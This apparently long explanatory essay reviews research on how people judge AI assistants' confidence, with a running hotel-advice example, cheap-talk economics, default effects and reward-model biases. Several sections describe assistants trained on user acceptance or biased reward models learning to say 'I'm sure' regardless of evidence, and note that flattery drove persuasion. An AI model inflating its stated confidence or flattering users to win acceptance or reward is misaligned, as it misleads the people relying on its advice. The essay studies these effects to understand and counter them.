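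People can learn to rely on a cue according to how well it predicts, if they get good feedback. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025), 909 people were asked to choose the best-value shape out of three, 40 times. For one group, the computer had already selected an option, a standard kind of nudge. The researchers varied how often this default was the best option and told nobody that it might be a clue. In test rounds where the default predicted nothing, participants followed it in proportion to how often it had been best before. They had seen the value of every option after each choice, far more feedback than most users of a chat assistant get.

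Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants learned whether to trust an AI assistant only when they received feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an assistant and could then change their answers. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

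### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well readers and language models could tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. They measured the internal confidence of three older models from their token probabilities. The 301 participants never saw these figures. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

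These are the results for the 122 participants who read the models' default explanations:

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates were much further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' own probabilities were. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

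The other 179 participants read explanations that began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations came in three lengths, from about nine words, enough for only the phrase and the answer, to a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. The researchers spread the nine combinations of phrase and length evenly over the questions, so neither phrase nor length indicated whether an answer was right. Participants still rated answers as more likely to be right when the phrase was surer or the explanation was longer.

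The extra length didn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference consistent with chance. Length is therefore the experiment's clearest example of a feature that persuades without informing. The long explanations gave reasons that an expert could have checked, but most participants knew little about the subjects. Steyvers and colleagues think participants took length itself as a sign of accuracy.

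The phrases were just as uninformative at first, but only because the researchers had placed them without regard to the models' confidence. The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording followed its confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match, with "not sure" on low-confidence answers and "sure" on high-confidence ones. Both gaps narrowed considerably. The readers and the phrases were the same, so the improvement came from where the phrases were placed. Nobody had actually used an assistant that chose its words this way, and people who did might learn to rely on the phrases more.

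Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make readers' own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who read "I am not sure" could tell that the answer was doubtful, but they didn't know which of the other three options to choose instead. If the model's answer has a 39% chance of being right, the others average about 20% each, so a reader with no knowledge of her own should keep the doubtful answer. The warning would help her more if she could look the question up or leave it blank. Similarly, A's "I think" helped the traveller with two assistants only if she had another hotel worth switching to.

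### Which explanations deserve trust

Explanations can contain better evidence of whether an answer is right than their length, but people sometimes rely on the wrong features. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents, and then chose a final answer. The researchers scored each explanation on 57 features and measured how well each feature predicted that the agent was right and how well it predicted that the team would choose that agent's answer. In Brunswik's terms, they compared each feature's validity with its use.

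The features that best predicted whether an answer was correct were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation reflected what the question asked (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Quotations (70%) and similarity to the question's wording (66%) best predicted the teams' choices. Only one feature, whether the explanation pointed to specific clues in the question, was among the best predictors of both. In one round, players correctly switched from their own answer, which an agent had backed with 95% confidence, to the answer of an agent with 80% confidence, because they trusted its citation more.

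These results are correlations, and easier questions may produce both better explanations and more right answers. The teams' final answers were also right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first guesses, so they can't have used the explanations very badly.

The confidence scores were less helpful. Teams were right 52% of the time when they followed the scores, although they seldom gave the scores as their reason. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent said carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly said nitrogen with 87%. Each agent's score might have been a reasonable guide to its own answers, but the teams needed scores they could compare across agents.

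Jones and colleagues found that people were much more likely to adopt an answer after discussing it with an assistant than after reading a bare hint that named the answer. If discussion helped people judge an answer, true claims should have been easier to argue for than false ones, but the researchers found this advantage only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A conversation combines fluent prose with arguments and replies to objections, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fluency.

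### Scores, diagrams and highlighting

Designers have tried to help by displaying uncertainty next to the answer or inside it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such displays on 192 people. Each participant judged eight difficult medical questions with the help of the same prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score (relation-level uncertainty). A fourth saw the text with the less probable words shaded red (token-level uncertainty).

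The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4%, without any display, to 73.0%. Agreement with right answers rose by about 6 points, and agreement with wrong answers rose by 6 to 11 points, depending on the analysis. By these two measures, the shading persuaded people without informing them, possibly because token probabilities depend partly on wording. A word may be improbable only because it has several good synonyms, while a false statement stays unshaded if the model was likely to produce it. Readers may have taken the unshaded text as confirmed.

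The diagram hardly changed agreement (66.9%) but reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked on the links in the answer 32% of the time, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web 25% of the time, compared with 34%. The checking that remained, however, was better directed. Those who saw the diagram searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, while the group with no display showed no significant difference. The diagram may therefore have helped participants judge which answers to check.

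None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The reduced checking therefore did little harm here, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle by searching. One participant who reported careful checking and great confidence got half the answers right. A display that discourages searching could do more harm when a quick search would settle the question. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail.

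*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on a much larger scale. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons alone, source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or no indicator. High and low confidence appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so the confidence indicators gave no information about whether an answer was right.

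People still responded to the meaningless confidence indicators. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicators affected people's judgement as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. Labels earned slightly more trust than percentages, but perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

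Participants rated somebody else's conversation, so their ratings may understate or overstate how people would respond to answers in their own conversations. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect.

Percentages may have failed to do better because people disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated "85%" would mislead her.

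### Hedges that lower acceptance of everything

A warning can also persuade without informing, by making people reject good answers along with bad ones. The experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024) tested hedging phrases like the one in its title. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging reduced people's confidence in the AI and their acceptance of its answers without making their decisions more accurate. Warren and colleagues mention an experiment with a similar result, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

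*Referential Uncertainty* shows how this can happen. Its participants judged whether an AI had picked the puzzle piece that its human partner described. These are the acceptance rates over all moves, whether or not they carried a hedge:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
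| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, with hedges placed by the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty lowered acceptance more for right moves than for wrong ones. They were a weak sign of error, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, because 69% of the hedged moves were wrong compared with about 64% of all moves. The difference from the description alone was not statistically significant, so these hedges may have done no harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

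The precise description did help, without making the AI sound less sure. Participants rated the AI's apparent confidence at 86 out of 100 with the description and 85 without it. They could compare the piece the AI said it had placed with the piece its partner had asked for. Similarly, an assistant could tell a traveller which street a hotel's rooms face and when guests last complained about noise, so that she could judge the recommendation without relying on how sure the assistant sounds.

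### The cues compared

The table summarizes what each cue did in these experiments. "Tells the reader" refers to the systems the researchers tested, most of which used models from 2025 or earlier.

| Cue | What it does to acceptance or belief | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Little: a single score left agreement about the same in the medical experiment, and high-confidence indicators raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points in Warren and colleagues | Depends on the system's record; scores from different systems were a poor way to choose between them |
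| Verbal phrase | Surer phrases raise belief, and hedges lower acceptance | Nothing when placed at random, but a good deal when it follows an accurate estimate of confidence |
| Length | Longer explanations raise belief | Nothing that readers in Steyvers and colleagues could use |
| Fluency | Probably raises acceptance, since conversation beat a bare hint, but Jones and colleagues did not test fluency separately | Probably little, since false claims were usually about as persuasive as true ones |
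| Explanation | Trivia teams favoured quotations and familiar wording | Coherent reasoning and specific clues from the question went with right answers |
| Highlighting | Red shading raised agreement by about 6 points; an earlier experiment found that highlighting lowered acceptance | Shading by word probability did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones |

The entries in the last column can change when a model is retrained or updated. Length would become informative if a developer trained a model to write at length only when it had good evidence. If an update made Assistant A say "I'm sure" about every hotel, the phrase would stop being informative, but the traveller would still see it and trust it as before. She would discover the change only if she noticed that "I think" had disappeared, or after staying in some hotels that turned out to be noisy.

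## What happens when the adviser gains from being believed?

An update that made Assistant A say "I'm sure" about every hotel might be deliberate. If the company that runs A earns a commission on each booking, and travellers book more often when A sounds sure, the company has a reason to want such an update.

### When sounding sure costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, whether it is true or false. Saying "I'm sure" is usually cheap talk, so how much the listener can learn from it depends on what the speaker wants the listener to do.

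Suppose a human travel agent knows what Assistant A knows. Half the hotels on his list have a 90% chance of being quiet and half have a 60% chance. The traveller values a quiet night at 1, a noisy one at 0, and a night at her usual chain hotel at 0.8. If the agent only wants her to sleep well, he says "I'm sure" about the first half and "I think" about the second. She books the hotels he is sure about and stays at the chain hotel otherwise, for an average value of 0.85.

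Suppose the adviser earns a commission on every booking. If the traveller believed his "I'm sure", he would say it about every hotel. She can work this out, so she learns nothing from the phrase. She never books, because a 75% chance of quiet is worth less to her than the chain hotel. He earns nothing, although honesty would have brought him 50 bookings in 100. Promising to be honest won't help, because he would gain by breaking the promise as soon as she believed it.

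He would do better if he could bind himself to a rule. If he said "I'm sure" about all 50 of the better hotels and 25 of the others, 60 of those 75 hotels, or 80%, would be quiet. That is just enough for her to book, so he would get 75 bookings. The phrase would be informative, with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, but she would gain nothing over the chain hotel. Economists call the design of such rules Bayesian persuasion. A developer can come closer to this kind of commitment than a travel agent can, because the process that determines a model's wording stays fixed until someone changes the model.

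If an adviser always wants a "yes", its words carry no information in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course). Most advisers have interests that partly match those of the person they advise, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) works out what they can credibly say.

In a simple version of their model, a room is worth between €0 and €100 a night to the traveller, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows the value. She wants to spend exactly what the room is worth, while he wants her to spend €10 more. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the difference between what she spends and what they want her to spend. If she believed the exact figures he gave, he would add €10 to each one. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and she could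 no longer learn anything from an exact figure.

The agent can still credibly make a vaguer statement, such as whether the room is worth more or less than €30. She then spends €65 or €15, the midpoints of the two ranges. He has nothing to gain from lying. If the room is worth exactly €30, he would like her to spend €40, and both amounts are €25 away from that. If it is worth less, he prefers €15, and if it is worth more, he prefers €65. If he wanted her to overspend by only €5, he could distinguish three ranges, and at €1 he could distinguish seven. At €25 or more, he could not credibly tell her anything about the room's value. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, equilibrium advice consists of ranges like these. They also showed that, if the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better the closer their preferences are.

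If their interests coincide completely, the model allows full honesty. According to Pulford and colleagues, Thomas and McFadyen similarly showed mathematically that their confidence heuristic reliably leads two people to the best outcome when both want the same one. But common interests don't guarantee honest confidence. If everyone ignored expressions of confidence, nobody would have a reason to express it accurately, so this would also be an equilibrium. Thomas and McFadyen also assumed a social norm of expressing confidence in proportion to knowledge. Pulford and colleagues leave open whether the heuristic still works when people are partly competing.

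An adviser who always wants a sale can still be honest about some things. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. A travel agent on a flat commission could therefore credibly say which of two hotels is quieter, but not that either is quiet. Wolitzky notes that such honesty may be fragile. A slightly higher commission from one hotel could determine the agent's answer.

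### Defaults as advice

Advice can also be implicit in how someone presents a choice. The best-studied case is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) concluded from four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving that people see the default as the recommended option.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, describe two experiments. In the first, some participants read that policymakers had made organ donation the default, and others read that the default was not to donate. The first group was more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. In the second, participants imagined setting the default for their state. Those who were willing to donate, or thought people ought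 to, were much more likely to make donation the default. A default does therefore tend to reveal its setter's opinion, so the inference in the first experiment was sound.

McKenzie and colleagues propose a test of whether it is rational to respond to such a cue. A rational response would change people's choices by the amount expected from how much the cue changes their beliefs and how much those beliefs matter to the choice. They cite research in which the choice between descriptions such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality" affected people's judgements less when they were prevented from drawing inferences from the wording. This at least partly supports the rational-deference view. But a traveller who correctly infers what a booking site recommends still has to consider whether the company's interests match her own.

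In an experiment first reported in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (2015), Altmann, Falk and Grunewald varied whether the adviser gained from being believed. The 288 participants were mostly students at the University of Bonn. In each of 50 rounds, a chooser guessed whether a set of nine cards contained more red or more black cards, and earned 50 points for being right. The chooser saw either two or five of the cards. The adviser, called the default setter, saw none, but received a message about the majority colour that was right 80% of the time, and then chose red or black as the default. The chooser could accept the default or opt out with one extra click.

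In one condition, setters also earned points when the chooser was right. In another, they earned points whenever the chooser picked red. In the third, half the setters had the first incentive and half had the second, and choosers didn't know which kind of setter they had. The third and fifth columns below are calculated from the experiment's figures. The fifth gives the rate at which choosers who went by their cards alone accepted the default.

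| Setters' interests | Default matched the setter's message | Default was right | Default accepted | Accepted if choosers ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the chooser's | 98% | 79% | 90% | 62% |
| Mixed | 75% | 65% | 74% | 56% |
| Always gain from red | 56% | 54% | 58% | 52% |

Setters revealed less information as their interests diverged from the choosers', and choosers deferred less. An acceptance rate exaggerates deference because it also counts defaults that agree with what choosers already thought. The last column shows that even when defaults were nearly worthless, more than half would have matched the choosers' existing views.

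Choosers also considered their own evidence. When interests were the same or mixed, those with weak evidence relied heavily on the default. Those who had seen at least four cards of one colour out of five almost always rejected a default that contradicted their evidence. They were right to do so, because someone who sees four cards of one colour out of five has a 94% chance of knowing the majority colour, while the setter's message was right only 80% of the time.

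Suppose that in the mixed condition, the setters who gained from red always chose red and the others were honest. Then 75% of defaults would match the setter's message, as observed. A black default could come only from an honest setter and would be right 80% of the time, while a red default would be right only 60% of the time. A listener who knows what her adviser stands to gain can therefore give full weight to advice that goes against his interest and less weight to the rest. For the same reason, if a booking site earns commission, its assistant's hedged recommendations deserve more trust than its confident ones.

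Under the theory, setters who always gain from red should reveal nothing, so the first figure in the bottom row should be 50%. Altmann and colleagues attribute the excess over 50% mainly to a subgroup of setters with a strong preference for honesty. Choosers with middling information followed defaults from setters who always gain from red somewhat too often, and lost money as a result. Choosers who did poorly on a cognitive reflection test were especially likely to follow such a default against their own evidence.

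The published version, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald's *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), adds an experiment in which people were more likely to follow defaults than equally informative advice. The plan, registered as *Defaults vs. Direct Advice* (2018), was for the informed player to set a default in some sessions and send a message in others, with 576 people making 14,400 choices. The result is harder to reconcile with a purely rational account, because Bayes' rule treats two cues with the same likelihood ratio alike. Participants may have wrongly believed that defaults were more reliable, or they may have preferred to leave things as they were. In either case, part of a default's influence is merely persuasive, even when the default also carries good advice.

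### Advisers who exaggerate at their own expense

Cheap-talk theory assumes that advisers choose their words to serve their interests. If so, they should stop exaggerating once clients punish it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 online workers, who predicted whether each of ten stocks would end up above or below a reference price and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

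Some participants made their predictions in private. The others acted as advisers, and a partner saw their confidence before deciding whether to pay for the prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle. The partner was really an algorithm based on the choices of earlier participants. In the first round, each extra point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. In later rounds, if the previous prediction had been right, confidence made no difference, and if it had been wrong, each extra point lowered the odds by 5%.

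Participants were right only 53% of the time, so high confidence was a bad strategy, but advisers were more overconfident than the private group overall and still were in the tenth round. People in the private group became less overconfident after a mistake, while advisers showed no such change, although the difference between the groups' reactions was not quite statistically significant. In Van Zant's other studies, advisers expressed more confidence than they privately held when they were reminded that others would judge their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Van Zant concludes that they were promoting themselves, not deceiving themselves or trying to help.

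The extra overconfidence was small, however. Average confidence was about 81%, and the figures imply that advisers were only about 3 points more confident than people with no audience, so most of the gap between confidence and accuracy had nothing to do with selling. Advisers may also have failed to notice that overconfidence was punished, because they had at most nine rounds of noisy feedback. The evidence was inconclusive on whether advisers who received the clearest signals that overconfidence lost them sales exaggerated more than people with no audience. The experiment shows that mild, irregular punishment doesn't eliminate exaggeration, but a heavier penalty might.

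### From acceptance to inflated confidence

The same problem arises when developers train an AI assistant on acceptance, even if the assistant has no interest in commissions. In Jain's illustration, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one. If travellers accept 80% of recommendations that come with "I'm sure" and 40% of those that come with "I think", the first phrase earns an average reward of 0.55 and the second 0.15, whether or not the hotel is quiet. Reinforcement learning therefore makes "I'm sure" more common, for the 60% hotels as well as the 90% ones, until Assistant A talks like Assistant B.

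Once travellers noticed that "I'm sure" had lost its meaning, they would accept fewer of these recommendations. But the adviser would not necessarily start hedging again. Travellers used to hearing "I'm sure" about everything would take "I think" as a serious warning, so hedging would still earn less.

When developers train on ratings instead, the reward model takes the traveller's place, and it may favour confident answers in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, on plain answers ("The answer is...") and the same answers hedged with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong answers. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged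 wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would give its top score to "high" on right answers and to "low" on wrong ones. Across the five models, the correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness ranged from almost zero to 0.35, so even in the best model the label that scored highest depended only weakly on whether the answer was right.

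Reward models can also exaggerate the tastes of the people whose judgements they learn from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as they could. They compared the choices of reward models and of language models used as judges with the majority view of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority view in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models' choices differed more than half the time. On average, these features had a slightly negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

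A possible explanation lies in the training data, where annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of two answers contained it. A reward model could learn this slight preference as a general rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may do well because they are hard to prove wrong. Both jargon and vagueness can make an answer seem authoritative without giving the reader anything to check, although neither is a statement of confidence.

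Training a model on human judgements can have a similar result. Wen and colleagues found that people's approval of a model's answers rose during RLHF with little gain in correctness.

Models trained this way don't always become more confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model using the reward model that had scored 0.35 in the label test. Ordinary training did not change its stated confidence or its accuracy. They then repeated the training with a penalty for long answers, a common remedy for wordiness. The answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

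Lamparth and colleagues explain that the penalty closed off one way of earning reward, so training pushed the model towards another. The reward model already favoured confident answers, but this had little effect until the developers corrected a different bias. A developer who tested only the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers could miss the overconfidence, because it appeared in the newly trained model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

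### Can outcomes keep confidence honest?

Defenders of learning from users reply that a developer can penalize unearned confidence. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie. A penalty for confident mistakes moves an assistant away from the cheap-talk end, and the hotel figures show how large that penalty would have to be.

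Saying "I'm sure" instead of "I think" raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 80%, which adds 0.4 to the assistant's expected reward. Suppose the developer deducts a penalty whenever a traveller books after "I'm sure" and the hotel turns out to be noisy. This happens 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) for a hotel that is 60% likely to be quiet, and 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1) for one that is 90% likely. With a penalty between 1.25 and 5, the assistant gains from saying "I'm sure" about the 90% hotel but not about the 60% hotel. With a smaller penalty it would always say "I'm sure", and with a larger one it never would, so the phrase would be uninformative in both cases.

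A developer who learns about every noisy night can hit that range fairly easily. If only one disappointed guest in ten complains, the penalty has to be between 12.5 and 50, and a developer who doesn't know the complaint rate could easily miss the range. People also check confident advice less, as they did in the weight-guessing experiments, so complaints may be scarcest where the penalty is most needed.

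The scoring-rule training of Damani and colleagues avoids the guesswork, because the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. But this no longer holds if the developer also rewards acceptance. Suppose the assistant states a confidence *q* when its true chance of being right is *p*, and each extra ten points of stated confidence makes acceptance two points more likely. Leaving out terms that don't depend on *q*, its expected reward is

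0.2*q* − (*q* − *p*)²

which is highest when *q* is *p* + 0.1. The assistant would call a 60% hotel 70% and a 90% hotel 100%. A listener could learn to subtract ten points, as with Assistant C, except at the top of the scale, where every chance of 90% or more would become 100%. If the developer could check only a quarter of the outcomes, the squared term would shrink to a quarter of its size and the exaggeration would grow to 40 points. Both kinds of hotel would then get 100%, and the number would carry no information about which was which.

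These calculations suggest that outcome feedback can work if there is enough of it to outweigh the reward for acceptance. Van Zant's advisers didn't change, but they had only a few rounds to learn from, so they are not strong evidence against this. A developer can average over millions of responses, so a penalty too small for a person to notice could still change a model's wording.

Attempts to repair the reward model itself have had mixed results. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. Afterwards, all five reward models favoured plain answers on questions they could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall. In the test with confidence labels, a similar correction raised one reward model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but, at the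 same strength, lowered the best performer's from 0.35 to 0.13. The best performer's preference for confidence partly reflected correctness, so the correction removed useful information along with the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples that marked the padded or vague answer as worse, which reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

A traveller who doubts the developer's safeguards could consult a second assistant. Wolitzky shows that a listener can keep two advisers honest by responding to disagreement in a way that both dislike, such as booking nothing. But if both assistants learned from acceptance, they might both say that every hotel is quiet, leaving her no disagreement to punish.

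Outcome feedback is weakest for matters of taste, because the advice can change the opinion used as the outcome, as it did with the listeners' ratings of music. If being told "I'm sure you'll love the breakfast" led a guest to rate it more highly, the developer would record the claim as correct and reward the confidence.

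## What does acceptance reveal about preferences when deference is warranted?

Suppose a developer has kept Assistant A honest, so travellers have good reason to trust it. What should the developer conclude about a traveller who takes its advice?

### Choices depend on beliefs as well as values

The limited-evidence view is based on the point that a choice reflects beliefs as well as wants. This applies to far more than choices made on confident advice. Almost any choice is consistent with almost any preferences if the chooser has suitable beliefs.

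This is a serious problem for revealed preference theory, a long-standing approach in economics that equates preferring one option to another with choosing it. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Hausman (2023) calls the theory "completely untenable" and defends, against three critics, the view that a preference is a person's overall comparison of the alternatives.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a learning system can mistake a person's goal by overlooking her beliefs. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and she chooses between two short recordings of its movements. She wrongly believes that the robot's grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, and she picks the recording in which it moves left. If the system interprets her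 choice as though she knew the grid doesn't wrap around, it will infer that she wants the robot at the left-hand edge. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, a system can recover her goal even when her beliefs are wrong, if it models what she values separately from what she expects to happen next.

Separating a user's preferences from her beliefs can take a lot of data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an algorithm that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together, and notes that a few actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences. An AI adviser has access to the advice it gave, which most observers lack. If the user had little other information, that advice also indicates roughly what she believed.

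### Confidence about a fact

Suppose A recommends a quiet hotel far from the city centre. Half its users care most about quiet and the other half about a central location, and A doesn't know which kind of user it is advising. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| A says | Quiet-lovers who book | Centre-lovers who book | Likelihood ratio of a booking | Chance that someone who books is a quiet-lover |
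|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's quiet" | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| "I think it's quiet" | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |

The quiet-lovers are deferring sensibly, since a 60% chance of quiet is often not worth the journey but a 90% chance usually is. The centre-lovers don't care about noise, so A's confidence about it makes no difference to them. The few of them who book have other reasons, such as friends who live nearby.

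A booking after confident advice is therefore better evidence of a taste for quiet than a booking after hesitant advice. A refusal after confident advice is likewise better evidence that the user lacks that taste. Someone who turns the hotel down after "I'm sure" has only a 10% chance of being a quiet-lover, compared with 44% after "I think". A developer guessing each user's type from one response would be right 90% of the time after "I'm sure" and 60% after "I think". Discounting acceptances of confident advice, as the distortion view recommends, would give less weight to the better evidence.

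Ignoring the wording would also be a mistake, though a smaller one. If A uses the two phrases equally often, a system that pools the responses will assign an 86% chance of being a quiet-lover to everyone who books and a 31% chance to everyone who refuses. It would treat refusals after "I think" as stronger evidence against a preference for quiet than they are, because many come from quiet-lovers who doubted that the hotel was quiet.

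Confident advice has an advantage because some centre-lovers book for unrelated reasons. Among 100 users of each type, 10 centre-lovers book whatever A says. They make 10 of the 100 bookings after "I'm sure" and 10 of the 40 after "I think". If no centre-lovers booked, a booking after either phrase would show for certain that the user was a quiet-lover.

Hesitant advice can reveal more about how much a person wants quiet. Suppose the distant hotel costs a traveller €30 in taxis and the central one is certain to be noisy. With a 90% chance of quiet, she should book the distant hotel if a quiet night is worth more than about €33 to her. With a 60% chance, she should book it only if a quiet night is worth more than €50. So a traveller who books after hearing "I think" has shown a stronger taste for quiet, if quiet was her reason for booking. That is less likely after "I think", however. The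 distortion view is right that a user who needs a lot of reassurance may not want the thing very much, but that doesn't make her acceptance poor evidence that she wants it at all.

Confidence can also make acceptance less informative, if it persuades people who don't care about the fact in question. Suppose A said, "I'm sure it's quiet, and you'd be mad to stay anywhere else," and 95% of quiet-lovers and 60% of centre-lovers then booked. Quiet-lovers would be only about 1.6 times as likely to book as centre-lovers, and someone who booked would have only a 61% chance of being a quiet-lover. Giving the booking less weight as evidence of a preference for quiet would then be justified, even if the hotel was certain to be quiet.

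Assistant B's confidence is unearned, but a first-time user who hears "I'm sure" from B may believe it as firmly as she would have believed A. If so, quiet-lovers book 90% of the time and centre-lovers 10%, as before, and her booking is as good evidence that she wants quiet as it would have been with A. It is poor evidence that the hotel suited her, because a quarter of the hotels B recommends with "I'm sure" are noisy.

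A system that learns from B's users should therefore raise its estimate of how much the traveller values quiet, without changing its assessment of the hotel. If it only recorded that a quiet-lover had chosen this hotel, it might recommend the hotel to other quiet-lovers and repeat B's mistake. It could also make the opposite error, like the system in the treasure example. If it later learned from complaints that the hotel was noisy, and assumed that the traveller had known this when she booked, it would conclude that she doesn't mind noise, when she had booked to avoid it.

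### Confidence about the user's own taste

Now suppose the assistant says, "I'm 90% sure you'll like this museum." The claim is well calibrated, and the user knows almost nothing about the museum, so it makes sense for her to go. But going makes nearly as much sense for the one user in ten who doesn't yet know she won't like it. Suppose that 95% of those who would like the museum accept the recommendation, as do 90% of those who wouldn't.

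An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and raises the probability that she will like the museum from 90% to 90.5%. A rejection has a ratio of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, and lowers the probability to about 82%. People seldom reject such a confident recommendation unless they have information the assistant lacks.

A developer might get a very different ratio from people who found the museum without a recommendation. If 50% of those who would like it decided to go, compared with 10% of those who wouldn't like it, the ratio for a visit would be 5. That figure is correct for people who made up their own minds, but the system shouldn't apply it to people who followed its recommendation.

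| The user's response | Correct estimate that she will like it | Estimate using the rates for unadvised visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 90.5% | 98% |
| Rejects | 82% | 83% |
| Average over all users | 90% | 97% |

The system that reaches 98% has counted its own forecast twice. It gave a 90% probability that she would like the museum, and it told her so. She went largely because of that forecast, but the system then treated her decision as independent evidence for it.

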